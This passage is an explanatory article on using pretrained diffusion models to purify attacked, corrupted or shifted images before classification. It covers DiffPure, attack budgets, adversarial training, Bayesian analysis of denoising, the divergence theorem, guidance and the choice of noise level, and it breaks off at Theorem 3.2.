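# Pretrained diffusion models as test-time denoisers for corrupted, attacked and shifted inputs

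## Distribution shift, adversarial perturbations and diffusion models

Diffusion purification cleans an input, usually an image, before a machine-learning model processes it. The method adds random noise to the input, then uses a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to generate data by removing noise, to remove it. The downstream model, such as an image classifier, receives the result in place of the original. If the procedure works, it removes whatever was wrong with the input along with the noise. Neither network needs further training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as DiffPure, a defence against deliberate attacks on image classifiers. Researchers have since tried it on other kinds of damaged or unfamiliar input.

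### Why classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels on the training set, and the classifier is then usually tested on new examples from the same source. High accuracy on that test is evidence of how well it handles similar inputs, but of very little else. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.

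Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a horse. In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker with a copy of the network alters the photograph's colour values by a few levels each, in a pattern computed to make that network output "truck", while a person still sees the same horse. Ice on the lens or camera movement during the exposure produces a natural corruption, which degrades the picture but is not designed to fool the classifier. A charcoal drawing of the horse changes the style without damaging the image. It keeps the outline but loses the colours and coat texture, on which the network may have relied. An input can also show content never seen in training, such as a chest X-ray or a screenshot of a train timetable, for which the classifier may have no suitable label. Some content is familiar to the downstream classifier but not to the diffusion model, or the other way round.

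Natural corruptions and adversarial perturbations also call for different measurements. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the average probability, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$, that classifier $f$ still gives the right label $y$ after a corruption $c$ from a realistic collection $C$. Adversarial robustness is the minimum probability of a right label, $\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, over every change $\delta$ up to size $b$. Researchers can compute an average over a fixed list of corruptions, but they cannot try every $\delta$, so a published robust accuracy (the accuracy under a stated attack), unlike clean accuracy on unmodified inputs, may fall when somebody finds a better attack.

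Three image collections recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and horse. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to those 50,000 test photographs at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital damage). Software adds them all, including the fog, to imitate the effects of everyday causes such as low light (Gaussian noise), a camera moving quickly towards an object (zoom blur) and heavy compression (JPEG artefacts). Many studies use only the most severe level, which leaves 750,000 test images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) is one example.

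At that level of corruption, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Back to the Source* that the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 18.7%. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a more modern network, fell from 83.9% to 45.6%. People cope far better with this sort of damage, so the information needed for the right answer is often still in the picture.

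### Attack budgets and adversarial training

Researchers limit the size of an adversarial perturbation, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a horse with one of a truck. This limit is called the budget. Digital images typically store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. The usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255. Both budgets limit the largest change to any single value, written $\ell_\infty$. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, written $\ell_2$.

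Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain how changes this small could matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each value by a weight of size $m$, positive or negative, and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by 3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about 96$m$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 1.7$m$. In this toy classifier, the chosen perturbation therefore shifts the total over fifty times as much as random noise of the same size.

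It is less clear whether deep networks fail for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly, like the toy model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The toy model still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it has not held up as a full explanation of adversarial examples.

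To find the perturbation, an attacker who has the network's weights computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input. The loss measures the network's error on the correct label, and the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings any that have left the budget back within it, and repeats.

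The obvious remedy is to put such images into the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, PGD searches the allowed set $S$ for the perturbation that gives the highest loss $L$. Outside them, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. At a perturbation budget of 8 levels, adversarial training gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

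Those 2017 numbers are out of date, but adversarially trained models still lose accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, the robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 17.88 percentage points in clean accuracy. About half of that gap comes from differences in network design. Compared with ordinary networks of matching design, the robust models trail by 8.52 points, which is still a large loss when users mostly submit unaltered photographs.

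Robust accuracy of 100% is probably unattainable at this perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic training images, and their extrapolation to unlimited scale levels off near 90%. They also ran a small study in which they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated human accuracy at near 90% too, because the perturbation had changed roughly one attacked image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted.

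Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute and gives somewhat narrow protection. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. Nie and colleagues argue that most adversarially trained models withstand only the kind of attack they were trained on, which is a major reason to want a defence that makes no assumption about the attack.

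Diffusion models already contribute to adversarial training. They generated most of the 300 million synthetic images, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also aligned the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model, reaching 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy on ImageNet. All such work uses the diffusion model only to help train a new classifier. Purification instead uses it at test time, without training a new classifier. RobustBench's main leaderboard excludes purification because, as Huang and colleagues explain, it leaves out defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time. Adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence, often break them.

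### How a diffusion model works

Training a diffusion model begins with a fixed recipe for ruining data, the forward process. Given a clean image $x$ and a time step $t$, the recipe is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, a separate random draw with mean 0 and variance 1 for every colour value. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the start to almost 0 at the end, so the image fades out as the noise comes in. (Many papers write it with a bar, $\bar\alpha_t$, and keep the plain letter for a single step.)

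*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a common schedule of 1,000 steps in which the variance added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. At step 100, the coefficient is about 0.95 for the image and 0.32 for the noise. At step 300, the coefficients are roughly 0.63 and 0.78, so the noise dominates.

Some papers don't scale down the image and state only the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the added noise. Dividing the formula by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ converts it to this convention and gives $\sigma=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. At step 100, $\sigma\approx0.34$ on the −1 to 1 scale that these models normally use for colour values, or about 43 on the 0 to 255 scale.

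The network is trained to undo this. The training procedure picks a clean image, a time step and some noise, mixes them by the formula, and gives the network $x_t$ and $t$. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added. Training uses no attacked images or labels. The network learns a prior, which is a distribution over the kind of data it was trained on.

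A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image. Solving the forward formula for $x$ and substituting the predicted noise gives

$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The error in $\hat x$ is the error in the predicted noise multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, so at any given noise level a network that minimises one error also minimises the other. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) derives this equivalence in full. The multiplier is the same $\sigma$ as before, so the same error in the predicted noise produces a larger error in $\hat x$ when the noise is strong.

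The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. With little noise, these images are nearly identical, so their average is sharp. With a lot of noise, they may include a horse facing left, a horse facing right and a deer, and their average is a blur. One-step denoising outputs this average, while multi-step denoising uses it only to choose a direction in which to remove a little of the noise, then runs the network again.

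The theory of that gradual route relies on the score, $\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of images at noise level $t$. The score points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the scores as a field of local directions that leads back towards the data. Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also covers, relates the score to the average clean image above. The network's noise prediction therefore already gives an approximate score, $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$.

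To generate a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and follows these directions back to a clean picture. Each step of this reverse process has three ingredients, which *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) lays out as the predicted clean image, a portion of the predicted noise, and optional fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-s^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,z$$

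The path is random when $s$ is above zero, as in the original DDPM sampler (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). Setting $s=0$ removes the fresh noise and makes the sampler deterministic. This version, called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), can also skip steps, so it takes much less computation. The same choice exists in continuous time, where *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) presents both a random and a deterministic differential equation. Purification is still random with a deterministic sampler because the noise added to the input at the start is random, so two runs on one photograph will generally give slightly different results.

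### Changing the model or changing the input

One way to handle distribution shift, of which adversarial training is an example, is to retrain the downstream model on data that resemble the inputs it is likely to face. Retraining works best when the developer can predict the type of shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not help it with other blurs.

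Another response is to update the downstream model while it is in use. Tent adjusts a small set of the classifier's parameters on each batch of incoming images to make its predictions more confident, and the adjustments accumulate across batches. MEMO works on one image at a time. It makes several altered copies, updates the weights to make its predictions on them confident and consistent, then resets the network before the next image. Neither method needs labels. However, Gao and colleagues found that updating the model can hurt accuracy when batches are small, when similar images arrive together, or when several corruptions are mixed. Even MEMO, which avoids the batch problem, gave uneven results in their ImageNet-C tests, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 24.7% but lowering that of Swin-T, a newer design, from 33.1% to 29.5%.

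Purification changes only the input and leaves the downstream model alone, so the same purifier can be used with several classifiers. It treats each input separately, so the order and mixture of inputs make no difference. Damage to one image also does not carry over to the next, which is an advantage over a model that drifts as it learns.

"Without retraining" here means that the weights of both the diffusion model and the classifier stay frozen once the system is in use. The diffusion model still has to be trained beforehand, typically on the same clean images as the classifier. Each input also requires extra computation, which can mean many passes through a large network, and someone has to choose the noise level and the sampling procedure. Lee and Kim point out that these settings generally cannot be properly validated against an attack before it arrives, because the diffusion model's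 training involves no adversarial examples.

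## How purification works and the argument for it

Purification starts from a real input with a moderate amount of added noise instead of from pure noise, so it runs only the last part of the reverse process. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that SDEdit, an image-editing method from 2021, works in a similar way. Their contribution was to put the procedure in front of a classifier as a defence.

### The DiffPure procedure

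Before any input arrives, someone fixes the noise level $t^*$ on a scale from 0 (the untouched image) to 1 (pure noise). On the 1,000-step schedule described earlier, $t^*=0.1$ is step 100. An input $x_a$ then comes in, with or without an adversarial perturbation, and the purifier applies the forward formula to it once, with fresh Gaussian noise, to jump straight to $t^*$. This takes one line of arithmetic and no call to the network. The slow part comes next, when a numerical solver follows the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0:

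$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,[x+2s_\theta(x,t)]\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score, and $d\bar w$ is fresh random noise. Time runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative, which cancels the leading minus sign. Each small step therefore brightens the faded image slightly, moves it along the score towards more probable images, and adds a little new noise. A solver that takes every step calls the network 100 times when it starts from step 100.

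The classifier receives only the purified image, never $x_a$ or its noisy version. The purifier does not check whether anything is wrong with the input, so it processes ordinary photographs the same way as attacked ones. This is why purification lowers accuracy on untouched inputs.

### Earlier purifiers

The idea of cleaning an input with a generative model is older than diffusion models. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to turn a short random vector $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$ by training against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. For each input, the method uses gradient descent to search for the $z$ whose image is closest to the input, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The generator has learned to produce only ordinary images, so it should be unable to reproduce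 the perturbation. It may also be unable to reproduce an unusual but genuine photograph, though that matters less for the small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes used in the paper's tests.

Other researchers tried autoregressive models, which generate an image one value at a time, and energy-based models, which give more plausible images a lower score, called energy. An energy-based purifier moves the input towards lower energy in many small, noisy steps. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) write in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* that this typically takes more than 1,000 steps per image.

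Yoon and colleagues sharply cut the number of steps by using a network that had learned the score through denoising, as diffusion models do. They added Gaussian noise to the input before cleaning it, because noise larger than the perturbation could "screen out" the perturbation and because the noise made the input resemble the noisy images the network was trained on. Their method then took a few deterministic steps along the score and averaged the classifier's output over several runs. DiffPure kept the initial noise but replaced these steps with a diffusion model's own reverse process, in which the network is given the noise level at every step.

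Nie and colleagues list the earlier method at about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against an attack that only approximates the purifier's gradients. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) computed the gradients through the whole purifier and averaged them over 200 random draws, which reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) applies DiffPure's method to audio. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to video, but replaces the random noise with noise computed from the video itself so that successive frames stay consistent.

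### What an ideal denoiser returns

Suppose that the diffusion model had learned its prior perfectly. Many clean images $x_0$ could have produced a given noisy image $x_t$, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

$$p(x_0\mid x_t)\;\propto\;p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing these weights by their total over all candidates turns them into probabilities. The prior $p(x_0)$ measures how common the candidate is. The exponential measures how close the candidate, once faded by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, is to the noisy image. A candidate with prior probability zero also has probability zero in this distribution, however close it is. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that the exact reverse process returns a random draw from this distribution.

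The noise level determines how much a candidate picture's closeness to the noisy image counts relative to how common the picture is in the prior. Suppose a picture of a donkey and a picture of a horse differ only in 12 pixels around the ears. If each of the 36 colour values in that patch differs by 21 levels out of 255, the squared distance between the pictures is about 1 on the −1 to 1 scale. If the donkey was the original, closeness favours it by a typical factor of $e^{1/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level in the unscaled convention. That factor is about 77 at step 100 and only 1.4 at step 300. If the horse picture is ten times as common in the prior, the donkey is still likelier at step 100, by nearly 8 to 1, but at step 300 the horse is likelier by about 7 to 1, and a perfect diffusion model will usually turn the donkey into a horse.

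One-step denoising returns the average of this distribution. In the example at step 300, that average is a horse with faint traces of longer ears. Multi-step denoising draws one candidate, so it returns a sharp horse about seven times in eight and a sharp donkey otherwise. For an ideal model and an unattacked image, a random draw has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average, because the draw and the true image are independent draws from the same distribution.

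Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, worked out the average for the case where the prior is the training set. The ideal output is then a blend of training images, weighted by their closeness to the noisy input. They computed it for CIFAR-10, where it approaches the mean of the whole dataset as the noise grows. A useful network has to generalise beyond this formula, which can only return mixtures of training images.

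*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference on photographs with heavy added noise ($\sigma=1$). Denoising in one step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures. The multi-step process gave sharp pictures with invented details, sometimes showing a different object, and standard classifiers did worse on them than on the blurry ones. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the fresh noise added at every step, which destroys information about the original.

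That explanation fits a later experiment in the same paper, which used a deterministic multi-step sampler designed by Karras and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, the sampler raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy from 64.0% with one-step denoising to 73.0%, using 35 network calls per image. A vision transformer, which had handled the one-step images better, gained only 1.5 points. Sharpness seems to help most when the downstream model is sensitive to blur.

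Xiao and colleagues instead kept the random sampler, ran it many times, and took a majority vote of the classifier's answers. A single draw may contain the wrong details, but the vote estimates which label has the most probability in the Bayes distribution, and classification requires only that label.

### Four premises

The argument that purification should work rests on four premises:

1. The noise hides the unwanted change.
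2. The label survives the noise.
3. The diffusion model returns a clean input with that label.
4. An attacker cannot steer the denoiser.

Noise strong enough to hide the unwanted change may also remove the evidence for the label, as it did for the donkey. Nie and colleagues therefore expect an intermediate noise level to work best, and support this with a second theorem that bounds how far the output can be from the clean image as $t^*$ grows.

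The argument for purification requires the diffusion model's output to have the right label, but the output need not be the original picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, call exact recovery almost impossible and also unnecessary. Nie and colleagues had been more optimistic, writing that their purified images "match the clean images", which is a fair description at a glance.

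Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves images away from the originals. Their attacked CIFAR-10 images lay at an average Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the clean ones. After purification, the distance was 3.64 with the random DDPM sampler and 2.81 with the deterministic DDIM sampler. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796 with DDPM. Distance also increased on ImageNet, and when they replaced the attack with random perturbations. A plausible clean image drawn at random will differ from the original in many small details, so the increase should not be surprising in light of Bayes' rule. But it rules out the simple explanation that purification shrinks the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026)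 reports a compatible pattern, in which purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation's effect into a consistent direction and seldom restore the original response.

How much can an attacker move an image before the label changes? Xiao and colleagues derived an exact condition for a simplified purifier, which adds no random noise and always returns the single most probable candidate. Let $x_0$ be the true image and $x_0'$ a rival from another class. The true image beats the rival if

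$$(x_a-x_0)^\top(x_0'-x_0)\;<\;\frac{\|x_0'-x_0\|^2}{2}+\sigma^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_0')}$$

The left side measures how far the attack has moved the input towards the rival image. If the two images are equally common, the attacker has to move the input past the halfway point. If the true image is rarer, the logarithm is negative and the boundary is closer to the true image, and more noise moves the boundary closer still. The attacked input need not return to $x_0$, because any other image of the same class also gives the right label. The inputs that get the right label after purification therefore form a union of regions, one around each image of the class, which can extend much further than the region around $x_0$ alone. Classes with many similar examples, far from other classes, are the easiest to protect.

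The argument so far assumes a perfect diffusion model, but a real one is a neural network whose score estimate is reliable only on inputs like those in its training. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) quote the Bayes formula as the usual justification for purification and argue that it is no longer convincing once an attacker can compute gradients through the purifier. The attacker can then search for inputs on which the score estimate is wrong, so that the reverse process produces images that the classifier mislabels. Natural corruptions such as fog and camera shake are not chosen to exploit the model, so the argument for purifying them does not need the premise about attackers, though it still needs the other three.

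### What the divergence theorem proves

Nie and colleagues support the claim that noise hides a perturbation with their Theorem 3.1. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over images drawn from $p$, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after the forward process has run to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. The theorem states that

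$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t}\le 0$$

with equality only when $p_t=q_t$. In other words, the two populations become steadily harder to tell apart as the noise increases. The proof in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) also gives the rate, which is half the squared noise coefficient times the average squared gap between the scores of the two distributions.

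The theorem is correct, but it requires surprisingly few assumptions, as the version for discrete noise steps in *LoRID* (2024) shows. The proof uses the joint divergence between clean and attacked images over steps $t$ and $t+1$. Given the image at step $t$, both populations receive the same kind of noise, so step $t+1$ adds no difference and the joint divergence equals the divergence at step $t$. The joint divergence also equals the divergence at step $t+1$ plus a nonnegative remainder, so the divergence at step $t+1$ is no larger than at step $t$.

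The proof does not require Gaussian noise, image data or a diffusion model. Any processing that treats both populations alike has the same property. For example, replacing every picture with the same grey square reduces the divergence to zero. The theorem also applies to pictures of horses and pictures of trucks, which become harder to tell apart as noise increases, so adding noise also makes the correct label harder to recover.

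The argument also concerns whole populations of images, while a user cares about a single image. An attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image could swap every horse picture with a truck picture from the same collection. If the two classes are the same size, the attacked collection contains exactly the same images as the clean one. The divergence between them is then zero at every noise level, even though every horse and truck picture has the wrong label.

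For one image, adding noise turns the clean and attacked versions into two Gaussian distributions with a divergence of $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. If an attacker moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 levels, $\|\delta\|^2$ is about 12 on the −1 to 1 scale. The divergence is then about 52 at step 100, where the distributions barely overlap, and about 4 at step 300. After the attacked image is noised to step 100, the result typically fits the attacked image better than the clean one by a factor of more than $10^{22}$. By Bayes' rule, an ideal denoiser will give the clean image more weight only if the prior favours it by an even larger factor.

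The prior may well favor the clean image strongly enough to remove the perturbation. Many perturbations look like faint static, which real photographs almost never contain, and in thousands of dimensions the resulting difference in probability can be enormous. But this changes what it means to say that the noise hides the perturbation. At low noise levels an ideal observer could still detect it, and removing it depends mostly on the prior. The noise mainly makes the input resemble the noisy images the network was trained to clean, which was the other reason Yoon and colleagues gave for adding it.

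A real classifier is not an ideal observer, so noise can still disrupt the attack directly. In speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed person, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) attributes most of the robustness to the noising alone. Noise would help the toy linear classifier from the previous section less, because at step 100 it shifts the classifier's total by about $9m$, while the attacker shifts it by $96m$.

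Later papers have often read more into the theorem. *NADD* (2026), for instance, takes it to imply that the forward process eliminates adversarial perturbations if the diffusion model is well trained. Liu and Wei tested whether closeness between the two populations predicts robustness. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a standard network extracts from them. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the clean set, but across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy.

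### Guidance towards the input

If strong noise makes the output drift, an obvious remedy is to keep reminding the diffusion model of what the input looked like. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, did this by adding a pull to every reverse step. An ordinary step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Their version shifts the mean:

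$$\mu\;\to\;\mu-s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,x_{a,t})$$

Here $x_{a,t}$ is the input with noise added to match the current step, $D$ measures the difference between the two images, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. Guidance was meant to allow strong noise without the drift. Wang and colleagues also found that several rounds of purification with a little noise in each worked better than one round with a lot of noise, but accuracy fell again with too many rounds.

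Guidance effectively gives closeness more weight in the Bayes formula, but it measures closeness to the input, which may itself be damaged. Wang and colleagues justify guidance by noting that an attacked image is close to the clean one in pixel values, so an output that stays near one also stays near the other. They also warn that guiding too strongly will preserve the perturbation. For small attacks, a moderate strength may work. But fog can change nearly every pixel by many times the usual attack budget, so guiding the output towards a foggy photograph largely means guiding it towards the fog. Methods for natural corruptions therefore tend to guide only part of the picture, such as its coarse layout.

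Zhang and colleagues object to the pull even for small attacks, since it may keep the image in the region where the classifier errs. Instead, they guide the process towards images that the classifier labels with high confidence, whichever label it gives. This is meant to keep the image away from the boundary between classes, where small random changes can flip the label. They also leave out the initial noise, arguing that it does not help and may change the content. However, the purifier now depends on one particular classifier, and because a successful attack makes that classifier confident in the wrong label, the guidance could reinforce the error.

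Some purifiers generate an image from pure noise, using the input only as guidance. *NAPPure* (2025) classifies them separately from DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then denoises it. Anything the output shares with the input, including any surviving part of the perturbation, must then come through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues point out that an attacker can also exploit this guidance. By their account, earlier implementations left it out when computing the attacker's gradients, which made guided purifiers look more robust than they were.

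## How much noise to add

Adding more noise hides the unwanted change better but makes the label less likely to survive, so the first two premises conflict. A toy example with exact answers shows this tradeoff. Experiments on real images then show roughly which noise levels work well. The right level depends on the attack, the kind of image and the label.

### A worked example with two coordinates

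Suppose every image consists of two numbers, a class coordinate and a detail coordinate. The class coordinate is +1 for a horse and −1 for a truck, and both classes are equally common. The detail coordinate represents fine texture, and in clean images of either class it is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. An attacker takes a horse at (1, 0) and adds 0.3, or six standard deviations, to the detail coordinate. A classifier that relies on texture may now classify the image as a truck, although the class coordinate is still +1.

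For the detail coordinate, an ideal one-step denoiser returns

$$\hat d=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(d_a+\sigma\epsilon)$$

where $s=0.05$ is the spread of clean detail, $d_a=0.3$ is the attacked value and $\sigma\epsilon$ is the added noise. Nie and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in an appendix, to check the gradients they compute for their attacks. At $\sigma=0.05$ the fraction is one half, so on average 0.15 of the perturbation remains. At $\sigma=0.25$ it is 1/26, which leaves about 0.012, well within the normal variation of clean detail.

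Genuine texture shrinks by the same fraction. At $\sigma=0.25$, the one-step output keeps about 4% of the image's original detail. A multi-step denoiser replaces the lost detail with new texture that has nearly the normal spread (0.049) but is almost unrelated to the original. Liu and Wei measured a larger version of this drift on CIFAR-10.

The ideal denoiser favours "truck" whenever the noise pushes the class coordinate below zero. For an input at +1, the noise must shift it down by more than $1/\sigma$ standard deviations, which happens in about 0.003% of cases at $\sigma=0.25$, 2.3% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 16% at $\sigma=1$. Multi-step denoising has higher error rates, about 3.4% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 22% at $\sigma=1$, because it sometimes draws the less likely class.

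Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ handles this attack almost perfectly, but the attack was easy because it left the class coordinate unchanged. If the attacker instead moves the class coordinate from 1 to 0.2, which is still on the horse side, the same noise pushes it below zero in about 21% of cases.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Detail perturbation left (of 0.3) | Class lost, input at 1 | Class lost, input at 0.2 |
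|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | almost never | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | almost never | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.003% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 2.3% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 16% | 42% |

No row is best in every column. The least noise gives the best result against the attack on the class coordinate, but the table assumes an ideal denoiser. A real network learns from noisy versions of clean images. At $\sigma=0.05$, a value of 0.2 lies 16 standard deviations from the nearest class, so the training data would contain nothing like it. At $\sigma=0.25$ it lies 3.2 standard deviations away, which is rare but possible. Extra noise therefore brings an unusual input back into the range where the network is reliable, even when an ideal denoiser would not need that noise.

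The example also shows that noise cannot hide changes to a coordinate that already varies a lot between clean images. Suppose an attacker, or the weather, shifts overall brightness by 0.3, and brightness has a spread of 0.5. At $\sigma=0.25$ the denoiser leaves a shift of 0.24, because the shifted image is still ordinary. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

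### Converting timesteps into noise strength

Most papers give the noise level as a timestep, which means little without the noise schedule. The table below converts timesteps into $\sigma$ with the formula given earlier, $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Nie and colleagues do not state their schedule in full, so the conversion assumes they used the same one as Lee and Kim.

| $t^*$ | $\sigma$ (colour values from −1 to 1) | Where it appears |
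|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.26 | Nie and colleagues, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ attacks |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | Nie and colleagues, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ attacks |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | Nie and colleagues, ImageNet |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | Lee and Kim, best level on CIFAR-10 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | Nie and colleagues, faces |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | Nie and colleagues, faces |

Raising $t^*$ from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of five, multiplies $\sigma$ by ten. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on the same scale, so at $t^*=0.1$ the noise on a typical colour value is more than five times as large as the attack. An ideal observer could still detect the attack at this level, as the divergence calculation for a single image showed.

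The right noise level also depends on image resolution, because independent noise averages out over an area. If a horse's ear covers 3 by 3 pixels in a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, averaging over the ear cuts the noise to a third. In a 256 by 256 version of the same image, the ear covers 24 by 24 pixels, and averaging cuts the noise to a twenty-fourth. The same $\sigma$ therefore destroys less of a larger image, so a level that works on CIFAR-10 may not work at higher resolutions.

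The same timestep can also correspond to a different noise level on a different schedule. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) compared the usual schedule, which fades the image as it adds noise, with one that adds noise without fading. On handwritten digits, only a narrow range of timesteps worked well with the usual schedule, while nearly all timesteps gave similar robustness without fading. The paper attributes this to how quickly two nearby images become indistinguishable as $t$ grows. Part of the difference must come from measuring noise by $t$ rather than $\sigma$, since an ideal denoiser can undo the fading by rescaling the image, so only $\sigma$ matters.

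### What Theorem 3.2 bounds

The second theorem of Nie and colleagues limits the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat x(0)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

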